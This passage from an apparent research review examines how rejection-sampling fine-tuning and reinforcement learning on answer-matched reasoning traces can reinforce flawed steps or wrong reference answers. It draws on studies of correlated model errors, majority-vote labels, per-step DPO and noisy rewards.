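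### How often models make the same mistake

Which traces survive depends on the size of q. When a model wrote the reference answers, q depends on how often two models make the same mistake, which researchers have measured on a large scale.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models on thousands of multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. Among 349 models on the first, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance. Among 71 models on the second, which had fewer options per question, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Agreement was higher between models from the same company or with the same architecture, and between more accurate models even when they shared neither.

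Wrong answer keys may inflate these figures. If the stored answer to a question is wrong, two models that both answer correctly count as making the same mistake. That would make accurate models look more alike than they are. It seems unlikely to explain the whole gap between 42% and 13%, but it could explain part of it.

In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) measured whether models fail on the same problems, even if their wrong answers differ. The average correlation, where 0 means that failures are unrelated and 1 means that they coincide completely, was 0.68 between repeated samples from one model, 0.52 between models of one family, and 0.47 between models from different families. Using another company's model to write the references therefore helps only somewhat, because models from different families still tend to fail on the same problems.

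Together, these measurements give a rough value for q. Suppose the model writing the references and the model being trained come from different families, and each answers 60% of questions correctly. With a correlation of 0.47, the model being trained fails on 0.4 + 0.47 × 0.6, or 68%, of the questions that the reference model gets wrong. If both give the same wrong answer on 42% of the questions they both miss, q is about 0.29. If their failures were unrelated and their wrong choices random, q would be about 0.05. The estimate is crude because the inputs come from different tests, but it suggests that the 0.3 in the second and third illustrations is realistic for multiple-choice questions.

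For problems with numerical answers, q is probably lower. Liu had four models from different companies solve each problem once. All four gave the same wrong answer on 14.3% of questions in MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge test with ten options per question. The rate was 4.0% on OlympiadBench, 0.4% on MATH-500 and zero on the 60 AIME problems. These rates suggest that wrong answers vary more when there are no options to choose from, but they aren't estimates of q, because agreement among four models is a much stricter condition than agreement between two.

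The rate of shared mistakes on GSM8K was 1.4%, which is oddly high for easy problems. But *KisMATH* found faults in 2% of GSM8K test items, so in many of these cases the four models may have been right and the reference answer wrong.

Liu also examined the six questions in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, on which all four models gave the same answer and it was marked wrong. On two of them, the models were right and the grading script had failed to recognise it. The other four answers reflected shared habits. In one, every model gave an energy per mole, the textbook default, while the key gave it per gram. In another, every model made the same assumption about a particle accelerator and counted 2,500 revolutions instead of 3,536. If one of these models had written the answer key, the other three would have matched its mistake. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found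 signs of the same pattern in GPT-4.1 and Claude models, which sometimes chose the same wrong option with high confidence, but there were only 12 such questions and the result was not statistically significant.

All of these studies compare models with other models, so they are direct evidence about reference answers written by models but only indirect evidence about answer keys written by people, who may well misread different things than models do.

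Shared mistakes are also hard to spot in the traces. In *Detection Is Not Enough* by Hegde (2026), LLaMA-2-7B, an old and weak model, attempted GSM8K problems, and 67% of its wrong solutions contained no false equation. Often the model had misread the question or chosen a wrong plan, then calculated correctly. In one problem, ducks lay 16 eggs a day, and their owner eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. The model first multiplied the 16 eggs by the three eaten, then made no further errors and reached $82 instead of $18.

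Solvers who misread a question in the same way and then calculate correctly will all reach the same number, whereas arithmetic slips can produce almost any number and so seldom agree. Hegde remarks that a model tends to misread a question the same way every time, though the paper doesn't measure this. If so, a trace that matches a wrong reference answer will typically have correct arithmetic, and a script that recomputes the equations, like the one in Yuan and colleagues' procedure, will pass it.

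### When the model votes on its own reference answers

The key's mistakes overlap most with the model's when the model supplies the key. With majority-vote references, a model answers a problem many times, and its most frequent answer becomes the reference. If that answer is wrong, it is by definition the model's most frequent mistake. Every trace that voted for it passes the filter, so a wrong reference always has matching traces, and q is always larger than the model's chance of answering that problem correctly.

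Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate two reasons why a vote can go wrong. The model may favour a wrong answer, or it may favour the right answer and lose the vote through an unlucky set of samples. Take a problem with two possible answers, which the model gets right with probability ρ. With m samples, the probability that the vote differs from the model's true favourite is at most

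$$e^{-2m(\rho - 1/2)^2}$$

With more samples, a majority vote is very unlikely to miss the model's most common answer by chance, but this makes the reference wrong more often when that answer is wrong. If the model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer the other 60%, a single sample gives a wrong reference 60% of the time. A vote among 15 samples is wrong 79% of the time, and a vote among 101 samples 98% of the time.

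Liu's results show how often this happens on real problems. One column gives the share of wrong results for a vote among 12 samples from Qwen3-235B, and the other gives it for a vote among four different models, with one answer each.

| Problems | One model, 12 samples | Four models, one sample each |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 3.3% | 2.7% |
| MATH-500 | 4.8% | 4.4% |
| OlympiadBench | 34.6% | 26.6% |
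| AIME 2024 | 63.3% | 30.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 66.7% | 56.7% |

Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so those rates are imprecise. The single-model vote stopped improving at about eight samples. On AIME 2024, 57% of the votes were still wrong with 32 samples from one model, while four different models did far better with four samples in total.

Stronger models would get more of these problems right, so the wrong votes would shift to harder problems, which are also the most likely to lack a trustworthy answer. Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, call wrong answers that win the vote "false-popular" and likewise found that their share rises sharply with difficulty. Suppose the vote is wrong on 35% of problems, about the OlympiadBench rate. If the winning answer appears in 40% of samples when it is wrong and 80% when it is right, 21% of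 the kept traces end in a wrong answer.

Developers can discard questions when a model's answers don't agree well enough. In *CoT-Self-Instruct*, Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) had a model write each new question with an answer, then solve it again several times. They dropped the question if most of the new solutions disagreed with the first answer. In a variant, the majority answer became the reference if it won at least half the votes. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) likewise accepts a majority answer only if it is well ahead of the others. These rules filter out inconsistent answers but miss errors that the model repeats in most of its solutions.

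Agreement between different models is a better test, at least in maths. Liu's four models all gave the same answer on 85% of MATH-500 problems, and that answer was right 99.5% of the time. On MMLU-Pro, unanimous answers were right only 70% of the time. Any wrong reference that passes this test is a mistake all four models made, so a fifth model is likely to make it too.

Liao and colleagues supplement the vote with a separate check. A second model turns each solution into a short program, and solutions whose answer matches the program's output get extra votes. This should catch miscalculations, but it probably helps less with misreadings, because a program that follows the solution's mistaken plan will compute the same wrong answer.

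Even an uncorrected majority vote can be useful when the model's most common answers are mostly right. Liao and colleagues report that reinforcement learning on majority-vote references raised a 1.5-billion-parameter maths model's score on MATH-500 from 32.7% to 73.0%. But the gains may not last. In *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), accuracy rose and then collapsed as the votes grew less accurate, whereas training remained stable when the researchers masked the wrong references.

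## How does training turn a flawed step into a habit?

Once a flawed trace has passed the filter, training treats it like a sound one. The SFT loss weights every token equally, so training raises the probability of useless and wrong steps along with that of the step that solved the problem.

Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, print a trace that shows the difficulty. Betty wants a wallet that costs $100, and she has half the money. Her parents give her $15, and her grandparents give her twice as much as her parents. How much more does she need? The trace makes these calculations:

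1. The grandparents gave 2 × 15 = 30.
2. Betty received 30 + 15 = 45.
3. The total amount Betty needs is 100 × 2 = 200.
4. Betty needs 100 / 2 = 50.
5. She still has to save 50 − 45 = 5.

Step 3 is wrong, but no later step uses it, so the answer of $5 is still right. The filter therefore keeps the trace, and a model trained on it learns to write both step 3 and step 4.

The loss weights tokens equally but changes some of their scores more than others. A language model gives each possible next token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. If the model already gives a token probability p, the loss pushes its score up in proportion to 1 − p. That factor is 0.05 for a token at 95% and 0.9 for a token at 10%. So if the model was unlikely to write the start of step 3, training on this trace raises the scores of those tokens more than the scores of the routine text around them.

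Some developers overestimate the filter. *Aryabhata* (2025), which describes a model for India's engineering entrance exam, states that sampling four traces per question and keeping those with matching answers "ensures logical correctness". The training set included questions on which only one of the four samples matched. At that pass rate, about 16% of the accepted traces would be flawed under Rao and colleagues' assumptions.

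### What filtering does to the mix of traces

When a model trains on its own traces, the filter determines what changes. Without a filter, the updates would cancel out on average, because the model would be learning to write what it already writes.

In the ideal case the change is easy to calculate. Let p(y | x) be the probability that the model writes trace y for problem x. If the developer draws enough samples, keeps every match, and trains the model until it fits the kept traces perfectly, the new probability of a kept trace is

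$$q(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)}{P(\text{match} \mid x)}$$

and every other trace gets zero. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) derives this as the target of rejection-sampling fine-tuning. *RL's Razor* (2025) adds a proof that, of all the distributions that always match, this one is the closest to the original model.

Refitting the model to the kept traces divides the probability of each one by the same number, so their relative proportions stay the same. If 30% of a model's samples on a problem are sound, 10% are false positives that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning, and 60% end in a wrong answer, the refit model produces sound traces 75% of the time and false positives 25% of the time.

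| Trace | Before | After an ideal refit |
|---|---|---|
| Sound, right answer | 30% | 75% |
| Flawed, right answer | 10% | 25% |
| Wrong answer | 60% | 0% |

Measured accuracy rises from 40% to 100%, and the share of samples that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning rises from 10% to 25%. The filter has made the model better at this problem, because the 60% of samples that failed also had flawed reasoning. But it does not favour sound reasoning over lucky reasoning, so sound traces still outnumber false positives by three to one.

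The calculation assumes that the reference answer is right, that training on other problems doesn't interfere, and that the developer keeps all the matches. Removing duplicates, as Yuan and colleagues did, can raise the flawed share above 25%.

The flawed traces do no harm on this problem, because they all end in the right answer. They lead to errors when the model applies the flawed method to a problem where it doesn't work. A model that checks n = 1, 2 and 3 will correctly conclude that n² + n is always even. By the same method, it would wrongly conclude that n² + n + 41 is always prime. That expression is prime for every n up to 39, but not for n = 40.

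Whether a method spreads depends on how often it matches. By Bayes' rule,

$$\text{share after} = \text{share before} \times \frac{P(\text{match} \mid \text{method})}{P(\text{match})}$$

A flawed method becomes more common if traces that use it match the reference answer more often than the model's average trace on that problem, and less common if they match it less often. So the same 30%, 10% and 60% can lead to quite different results, depending on why the model fails. The three invented cases below assume that the model's choice of method carries over to new problems, but that it makes slips as often as before.

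| Cause of the 60% failures | Use of the shortcut | Accuracy where the shortcut fails |
|---|---|---|
| Other bad methods | 10% → 25% | 30% → 75% |
| Half from other bad methods, half from the shortcut giving a wrong answer | 40% → 25% | 30% → 75% |
| Slips while using the sound method | 10% → 25% | 30% → 25% |

In the last case, the model tries the sound method 90% of the time and does so correctly on one attempt in three. The shortcut is easy to carry out and always produces the matching answer, so the filter keeps a larger share of its traces. After training, the model tries the sound method only 75% of the time, and accuracy falls on problems where the shortcut fails.

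Accuracy rises in the other two cases, even on problems where the shortcut fails, but training on sound traces alone would have brought it to 100%. A developer who compared only the scores before and after training would see a large improvement in both cases and have no reason to suspect a problem.

### The link to reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning with a 0-or-1 reward has the same blind spot, because its update is almost the same. The aim is to raise the expected reward, which is the share of sampled traces that match. The direction that raises it fastest, called the policy gradient, is

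$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\, r(y)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big]$$

where π is the model, or "policy", and r(y) is the reward. A trace that fails has r = 0 and drops out of the average. What remains is the average of ∇ log π over the matching traces, multiplied by the pass rate. An RFT update on freshly sampled traces goes in exactly this direction. It contains no penalty for failures, which lose probability only because the matching traces gain it.

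Some methods do train models to make failed traces less likely. GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning for reasoning models, subtracts the average reward on a problem from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation. In the example above, with a 40% pass rate, each matching trace would get about +1.22 and each failure about −0.82. Sound traces and false positives would get the same score, so penalising failed traces doesn't teach the model to prefer sound traces over false positives.

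*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) gives a practical reason for leaving failed traces out of training. Training can keep lowering their probability without limit, which can ruin the model, whereas an objective built only on successes has an upper limit, so training stays stable.

Leaving failures out of training reduces measured accuracy surprisingly little. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) compared training with and without failures on maths problems, with the model drawing new samples in every round. On three benchmarks, training on successes alone raised the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 23.6% to 52.3%, or to 56.1% with a correction for the drift between the model and its samples. GRPO, which includes failures, reached 56.3%. Without failures, however, the variety of the model's output fell much faster, and its progress slowed after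 about 100 rounds. These scores are based on final answers, so they don't measure whether either method produced sounder reasoning.

RFT matches the policy gradient exactly only at the start, while the model being trained is still the model that wrote the traces. After that, RFT keeps fitting old samples. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) derives the relation from the inequality u ≥ 1 + log u, where u is the trace's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. Averaged over the matching traces, the left side gives the expected reward and the right side gives the RFT objective plus a constant, so RFT raises a lower bound on the expected reward. The two sides are equal at u = 1, but at u = 5 the right side is only 2.6. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) also notes that the bound loosens as the model moves away from the source of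 its data. RFT resembles the policy gradient least when the traces come from an entirely different model.

### The experiments of Setlur and colleagues

Setlur and colleagues were the first to test directly whether spurious steps in answer-matched traces do harm. GPT-4-turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro generated between 8,000 and 128,000 new problems in the style of GSM8K and MATH, with one solution each. The researchers then fine-tuned DeepSeek-Math-7B and Llama2-7B on these solutions.

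The error rate fell slowly as the number of problems, D, increased. It was roughly proportional to D^−0.15 on GSM8K and D^−0.05 on MATH, so doubling the data removed about 10% of the errors on GSM8K and 3% on MATH.

The fine-tuned DeepSeek model then wrote 100 traces for each problem. Of the traces that matched the answer, the researchers kept up to four that differed most from each other and trained the original pretrained model on them. This training worked as well as SFT on twice as many problems. Training on even one self-written trace per problem beat training on the GPT-4 and Gemini solutions by more than a percentage point. This is probably because the self-written traces were closer to what the pretrained model would write, so it could learn from them without memorising unfamiliar text.

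Setlur and colleagues also kept the problems fixed and added more traces for each. As the number of traces grew from 10,000 to 50,000 and beyond, accuracy levelled off on MATH and fell on GSM8K. They attribute this to flawed steps that a final-answer check can't detect.

That explanation is plausible, but the decline is weak evidence for it. In the runs with 8,000 problems, the error rates on GSM8K all lay between roughly 25% and 28%. The test set has about 1,300 problems, so each rate is uncertain by more than two percentage points either way. We would also expect a plateau if a sixth solution to the same problem added little new information.

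To test their explanation, the researchers searched the model's failed solutions for steps that were nearly always followed by a wrong answer, then inserted such steps at random places in answer-matched traces. In one resulting trace, Carl has taken 12 marbles out of a jar and lost half of them. He takes out 10 more, and his mother brings him 25. The trace correctly calculates that he has 6 + 10 = 16 before his mother arrives. The inserted step then adds 12 to get 28 marbles in the jar, but the later steps don't use that result, and the trace ends with the correct answer, 16 + 25 = 41.

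A model trained on these traces did worse on both benchmarks than the SFT model that wrote them, although every trace ended in the matched answer. The researchers read some of its output and found it "often producing more of such incorrect steps". This is the study's most direct evidence that a flawed step becomes a habit, but it is based on reading examples, and the paper doesn't report how many incorrect steps there were.

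The planted steps also differ from the ones a filter would normally let through. The formula for a method's share after training implies that an ideal refit makes a step rarer if it usually leads to a wrong answer. The researchers chose such steps and put them back after the filtering. Their experiment shows that bad steps in answer-matched traces can do real damage, but not how much damage the naturally occurring ones do.

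### Causal confusion

Setlur and colleagues explain the damage as causal confusion, a kind of mistake known from imitation learning, in which a system learns by copying recorded behaviour. For example, a driving program trained on recordings might learn that drivers brake because the brake light on the dashboard comes on, when in fact the light comes on because they brake.

In Betty's trace, the correct step "100 / 2 = 50" follows the wrong step "100 × 2 = 200". SFT trains the model to predict each step from everything before it, so the model can learn that doubling the price is a normal part of getting to the right number. The loss contains no signal that the wrong step was unnecessary.

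This does no harm on Betty's problem, because the model has also learnt what comes next. On a new problem, the model may double the price again and then use the result. Setlur and colleagues write that such steps can still lead to the right response on some training problems "but derail it otherwise".

### Measuring the value of a step

If the fault lies in giving every step equal credit, the remedy is to estimate what each step contributes. Take a partial solution, let a model finish it many times, and count how often the final answer is right. Call this success rate Q. The advantage of step i is the change in Q when the solution gains that step:

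$$A_i = Q(x, y_{1:i}) - Q(x, y_{1:i-1})$$

The table shows how this might look for Betty's wallet. The success rates are invented, but the study's own estimates also pointed to a spurious step in this trace. The last column gives each step's weight in advantage-weighted training, which multiplies the step's log-probability by exp(A/β). A is the step's advantage, and β, set to 0.3 here, controls how strongly advantages affect the weights.

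| Step | Success rate after the step | Advantage | Weight in RFT | Weight exp(A/β) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 0.60 | – | – | – |
| 2 × 15 = 30 | 0.65 | +0.05 | 1 | 1.2 |
| 30 + 15 = 45 | 0.70 | +0.05 | 1 | 1.2 |
| 100 × 2 = 200 | 0.40 | −0.30 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 100 / 2 = 50 | 0.90 | +0.50 | 1 | 5.3 |
| 50 − 45 = 5 | 1.00 | +0.10 | 1 | 1.4 |

The step that finds what Betty needs now counts about fourteen times as much as the doubling. Part of its high advantage comes from repairing the damage that the doubling did.

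A step can be true and still have a low advantage. In another of the study's examples, 4 apples and 3 pears cost $25, while 7 apples and 6 pears cost $49. Adding the two equations correctly shows that 11 apples and 9 pears cost $74, but this doesn't help to find the price of an apple, and a model that writes it is likely to fail to solve the problem.

A false step can also have a high advantage. In Trace 2 of the German course problem, the model removes two students too many but misses two others, so the errors cancel. If it reliably misses those two, removing two too many helps it reach the right answer. The advantage measures whether this particular model will reach the reference answer from a given step, so it has the same weakness as the final-answer check when errors reliably cancel.

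### Learning from failed samples

Setlur and colleagues used this idea to get information out of the traces that RFT throws away. They relied on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs consisting of a better text y⁺ and a worse text y⁻. The loss for a pair is

$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

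where π_ref is the model before this stage of training and σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the better text gains probability relative to the worse one.

Training on pairs that set a complete matching trace against a complete failed one brought no improvement over SFT. This method still labels every step by the trace's final answer, so it favours the bad steps in the matching trace and penalises the good steps in the failed one.

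The version that worked, called per-step DPO, goes like this:

1. The SFT model writes eight failed solutions to a problem.
2. For each step of a failed solution, the researchers estimate the chance of still reaching the right answer. They count a success if any of five continuations gets there.
3. They find the first step at which this chance is lowest, and cut the solution off right after it.
4. They pair the shortened solution, as the worse text, with a solution that reaches the right answer.

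The resulting models performed as well as models trained with SFT on eight times as many problems, while RFT matched SFT on twice as many. Per-step DPO also recovered more than six percentage points of accuracy in the experiment with planted steps. However, the factor of eight is based on the number of problems obtained from GPT-4 and Gemini and excludes the computing time for the extra continuations.

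The main results use only failed solutions, so they show that finding the bad step in a failure is useful. They don't directly show the value of finding bad steps in successes. A further experiment gives more direct evidence by also using low-chance steps from matching traces as worse texts, which reduced the error rate on MATH at every dataset size.

Setlur and colleagues also tried a simpler remedy without preference pairs. They dropped traces that contained a step with a particularly low advantage and fine-tuned on the rest. Accuracy then no longer stalled as they added traces. This is stronger evidence for their explanation of the plateau than the plateau itself, but it isn't a clean test because the new training set also included useful steps from failed solutions.

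### When the habit is already strong

The method depends on bad steps still leading the model to wrong answers. If the model has learnt to recover from a spurious step on every training problem, nearly all continuations reach the right answer, so the step looks harmless and further training strengthens it. Setlur and colleagues call this a "downward spiral".

They showed a similar effect in GPT-2, a small model from 2019, using a toy problem. The model sees a list of connections between numbered points, with two paths leading out from a centre, and has to write the path to a given endpoint. Only the first move is difficult, because the model can then copy the rest of the path from the list. SFT tended to make the model memorise first moves from the training set, which doesn't help with a new list. Choosing one of the two paths at random would succeed half the time.

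When the researchers started per-step DPO early, after 60 or 200 rounds of SFT, errors on new lists dropped sharply. Starting it after 580 rounds worked no better than continuing with SFT. By then, the memorised first move led to success so reliably on the training lists that its estimated value was high. If real maths problems behave the same way, a developer would need to look for bad steps before training on them for long.

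The study has other limitations. The reference answers came from GPT-4 and Gemini, and the researchers assumed they were accurate, so some of the damage attributed to spurious steps could come from traces that matched a wrong reference. The researchers always measured success by final answers, so a better score doesn't establish that the reasoning became sounder. They also used seven-billion-parameter models from 2023 and 2024, and the effects may differ in size in current models.

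### Later evidence

The best later support comes from traces that naturally contained surplus text. In *Diagnosing Harmful Continuation in Answer-Correct Long-CoT Training Traces*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) started with 4,780 long traces that all reached the right answer. Many continued after the answer was settled. A 27-billion-parameter model marked this extra text, and the researchers deleted it without changing anything else.

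| Model and source of traces | Original traces | Shortened traces |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, traces from Qwen3-235B | 36.3% | 45.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, traces from DeepSeek | 41.1% | 49.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, traces from Qwen3-235B | 81.4% | 83.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, traces from DeepSeek | 81.3% | 83.3% |

The figures are average accuracies on three maths benchmarks. The smaller model also learned to keep writing. Its responses averaged 3,479 tokens after training on the original Qwen traces and 1,906 after training on the shortened ones. Shorter text alone doesn't explain the gain in accuracy, because accuracy fell to 29.0% when He and colleagues cut the DeepSeek traces at random points, removing about as much text.

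This confirms that a model can learn useless parts of an answer-matched trace and do worse because of them. But much of the deleted text was probably repeated checking rather than false mathematics, so the result is weaker evidence about wrong steps. The effect was also far smaller in the Qwen model, which was already much better at maths. Most of that model's two-point improvement came from AMC 2023, a small benchmark and one of three used, so it could be partly noise.

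Preference training can also include false positives if the pairs depend on final answers. *PRO-Step* (2026) covers models that answer questions by searching through documents. When the preferred traces were chosen by outcome alone, 19.8% of them had a right answer but a flawed step. This fell to 10.7% when a second model scored the steps.

Slinko and colleagues tested a more direct way to avoid teaching bad steps to agents that repair software. A critic model marked the wrong steps in failed attempts, and the researchers kept those steps in the text but excluded them from the loss. The agent could learn to continue after a mistake without learning to make it. This raised the share of solved tasks by 3.7 percentage points, compared with 2.4 for ordinary RFT. The difference is small, and the experiment doesn't test false positives because the extra data came from failed attempts.

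*Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?* (2026) still uses the basic measure from 2024, training a small add-on to reject steps that lower a model's chance of reaching the right answer. Like the original study, these later ones don't count how often a model makes a particular reasoning error before and after training on naturally occurring false positives. Uesato and colleagues came closest by comparing answer-matched training with training on human solutions, but their raters disagreed too much to settle the matter. Flawed traces also aren't always worse training data than the alternative. In *Shape of Thought* (2025), models sometimes learnt more from a stronger model's wrong-answer traces than from correct solutions written by people.

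## How much accuracy is lost by training against wrong answers?

At realistic error rates, the loss is usually small. Accuracy fell by 1.5 percentage points when Zhu and Kang replaced a tenth of a maths dataset's reference answers with wrong ones, and by nearly 10 when they replaced all of them. Like most controlled tests of wrong reference answers, theirs used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), so applying the results to rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) is an inference.

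### From reinforcement learning to fine-tuning

Suppose the answer key for the German course problem gives 22 instead of 19. A model writes eight traces, of which four reach 19, two reach 22, and two reach other numbers. RFT trains only on the two that reach 22. GRPO, the reinforcement learning method described earlier, gives those two traces an advantage of +1.73 and the other six −0.58, so it also makes the four correct traces less likely. It then samples new traces from the updated model, and if the mistake has become more common, more of them match the wrong key.

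Under either method, a wrong reference can reinforce a mistake only if the model produces that answer, so findings about which wrong references do harm should carry over to RFT. The size of the accuracy loss may differ, however. A single round of RFT could well do less damage because it uses one fixed set of samples and doesn't train directly against the correct traces.

The most direct test would run RFT several times and vary only the share of wrong references, but published examples are hard to find. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) comes closest. It used 48,000 traces written by Qwen3-4B, of which 22,222 had right answers and 25,778 had wrong ones. Models fine-tuned only on the wrong-answer traces gained most of what the others gained. However, those traces failed in many different ways, whereas a wrong reference selects traces that reach one particular wrong answer. *Understanding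 the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) likewise found little change in accuracy after corrupting 5% to 20% of the steps in its training traces, but it didn't test wrong references.

### The reports of 2025

The dispute began with results that seemed too good for models trained on faulty rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes two of them. Shao and colleagues (2025) rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B at random, and its score on the MATH-500 benchmark rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Lv and colleagues (2025) rewarded wrong answers instead of right ones on 40% of questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% when no rewards were reversed. Shao and colleagues also trained on reference answers that were supposedly all wrong,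 and the result was within five points of training on correct ones.

Other models did much worse. In Lv and colleagues' experiment, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the rewards were reversed. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the tests with random rewards and with wrong majority answers as references. Both kinds of reward raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score noticeably, but Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained little or got worse.

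One explanation is that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had already seen the test problems. According to Gupta and Joshi, the model could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. If so, training might bring out answers the model had stored, regardless of the rewards. *Reasoning or Memorization?* also found that the standard chat format considerably lowered the untrained Qwen model's score, so part of the later gain was probably the model regaining points it had lost to an unfamiliar format.

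Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to clipping, a rule that limits how far one update can change a token's probability. As Gupta and Joshi describe their account, clipping strengthens the model's existing habit of code-style reasoning. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) rejects this, arguing that the bias from clipping is too small to carry a learning signal and that models outside the Qwen family also gain. It attributes the gains to the model's strength, and holds that clipped training with random rewards mainly changes how varied the output is. It also argues that contamination doesn't explain the gains, because the problems it used for training don't appear in the listed sources for Qwen2.5-Math. However, the model may still have seen the test problems. The cause remains unsettled, but on all three accounts a model's score can rise without the model learning anything from the answers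 it was trained on.

### Zhu and Kang's recheck

Zhu and Kang suspected that many of the "wrong" reference answers in Shao and colleagues' dataset were right. Qwen2.5-Math-7B had produced these answers to DeepScaleR problems. In a random sample of 20, eight were correct.

To clean the set, they had GPT-5 Pro list every valid answer to each problem, then removed any "wrong" reference that matched one. A script and a second model caught matches that differed only in form. GPT-5 Pro could make mistakes, but these would usually only remove references that really were wrong. The filtering removed the 16.4% mentioned earlier and left 12,769 problems. A manual check of 100 items found no errors in the second model's judgments of equivalence.

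They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on the cleaned wrong references. Accuracy was 9.0 points lower on MATH-500, 10.0 lower on AIME and 8.5 lower on AMC than after training on correct references. A third model, rewarded for putting any answer in the requested box, matched the model trained on wrong references or beat it by up to 5.6 points. The model trained on wrong references beat the untrained model on first attempts, but learning to format answers could account for all of that improvement.

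Random references were far worse. When every reference was a random whole number from 1 to 1,000, accuracy ended 6.7 to 27.8 points below that of the untrained model. The model would rarely match such references, but GRPO gives a single match among 16 samples a large advantage, about +3.9. A few accidental matches could therefore push the model hard towards bad traces, though the study doesn't establish that this caused the drop in accuracy.

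The loss grew steadily with the share of wrong references, from an average of 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%. Zhu and Kang conclude that no level of noise is safe. The trend fits that conclusion, but chance could explain much of the 1.5-point loss at 10%, which amounts to less than one question on two years of AIME problems.

Responses also became shorter. On AIME, the average length fell from 1,343 tokens with correct references to 932 with entirely wrong ones. Zhu and Kang take this as a sign of weaker reasoning, which seems plausible on problems that usually need long solutions.

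The damage was easier to see when the model had several attempts at each problem. On pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts, the model trained on wrong references scored below the untrained model for every k above 1, by up to 6.1 points. Its first attempts were slightly better than the untrained model's, but it could solve fewer problems overall. Training on correct references increased the number of problems the model could solve.

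Zhu and Kang explain this as a "confirmation bias loop", in which the model easily earns rewards by repeating mistakes it was already likely to make and stops exploring alternatives. The wrong references were the model's own earlier answers, so it could easily produce them again. Its average reward during training was 149% higher than with correct references, and the entropy of its output, a measure of how varied its choices are, was 9% lower. These figures fit the explanation, but the drop in entropy is modest, and entropy falls in any model that becomes more confident.

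Changing the algorithm didn't help much. Zhu and Kang tried five variants of GRPO with half the references wrong, including one that corrects the rewards for a known error rate, which they set to the true rate. No variant gained more than two points over ordinary GRPO on every benchmark, and all remained 3.1 to 7.3 points behind training on correct references. The correction assumes that errors occur independently of the question, but here each error was tied to a particular question.

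Their last experiment used mistakes that people had made. They trained five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, on two versions of 600 items from BIRD, a database-query dataset: the original, and one in which they had corrected 372 items by hand. Models trained on the corrected version scored 5.7 to 12.1 points higher on a separately corrected test set. This is good evidence that real annotation errors reduce accuracy, at least when they affect 62% of the data. It doesn't show that the models learnt the annotators' mistakes, and some of the loss could come from the original version having only 228 sound items to learn from.

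### Labels the model can and can't reproduce

Yang and colleagues separated those two effects by comparing "active" and "inactive" wrong labels. In practice, an active label is a wrong answer that appears among the model's samples, so training reinforces the mistake. An inactive label doesn't appear, so every trace gets a reward of 0, every advantage is 0, and the model learns nothing from that problem.

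Qwen3-4B-Base was trained on 800 maths problems with eight samples each. For inactive labels, the reference was text the model was very unlikely to write. For active labels, it was a wrong answer taken from the model's current samples. This is a severe test because the wrong reference changes with the model and always has a matching trace, whereas a fixed answer key would match less often.

| Share of wrong references | Maths, inactive | Maths, active | Other subjects, inactive | Other subjects, active |
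|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5% | 38.2% | 60.9% | 56.8% |
| 30% | 38.7% | 37.0% | 58.0% | 52.6% |
| 50% | 36.1% | 35.5% | 57.2% | 49.1% |
| 70% | 36.8% | 35.0% | 54.7% | 46.7% |
| 90% | 36.2% | 21.7% | 51.8% | 25.8% |

The maths columns average six benchmarks and the others average three. The untrained model scored 24.8% in maths and 27.7% in other subjects. The table has no run with entirely correct references, so we can't use it to calculate the total loss at each level.

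Active labels did more harm at every level, but in maths the difference was only 0.6 to 1.8 points at levels from 30% to 70%, which could easily be chance. The difference was clear at 90%, where the model ended up worse than before training. In other subjects it was more consistent, at 4 to 8 points for levels up to 70%. Larger maths runs with half the references wrong also support the distinction, with gaps of 2.7 points with 4,000 problems, 6.3 for Qwen3-8B and 6.1 for a Llama model.

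The inactive columns suggest that losing problems lowers accuracy only slightly. Between 30% and 90%, the number of usable problems fell from 560 to 80, yet accuracy in maths fell by only 2.5 points. If the same holds for RFT, a wrong reference that no trace matches does very little harm to accuracy.

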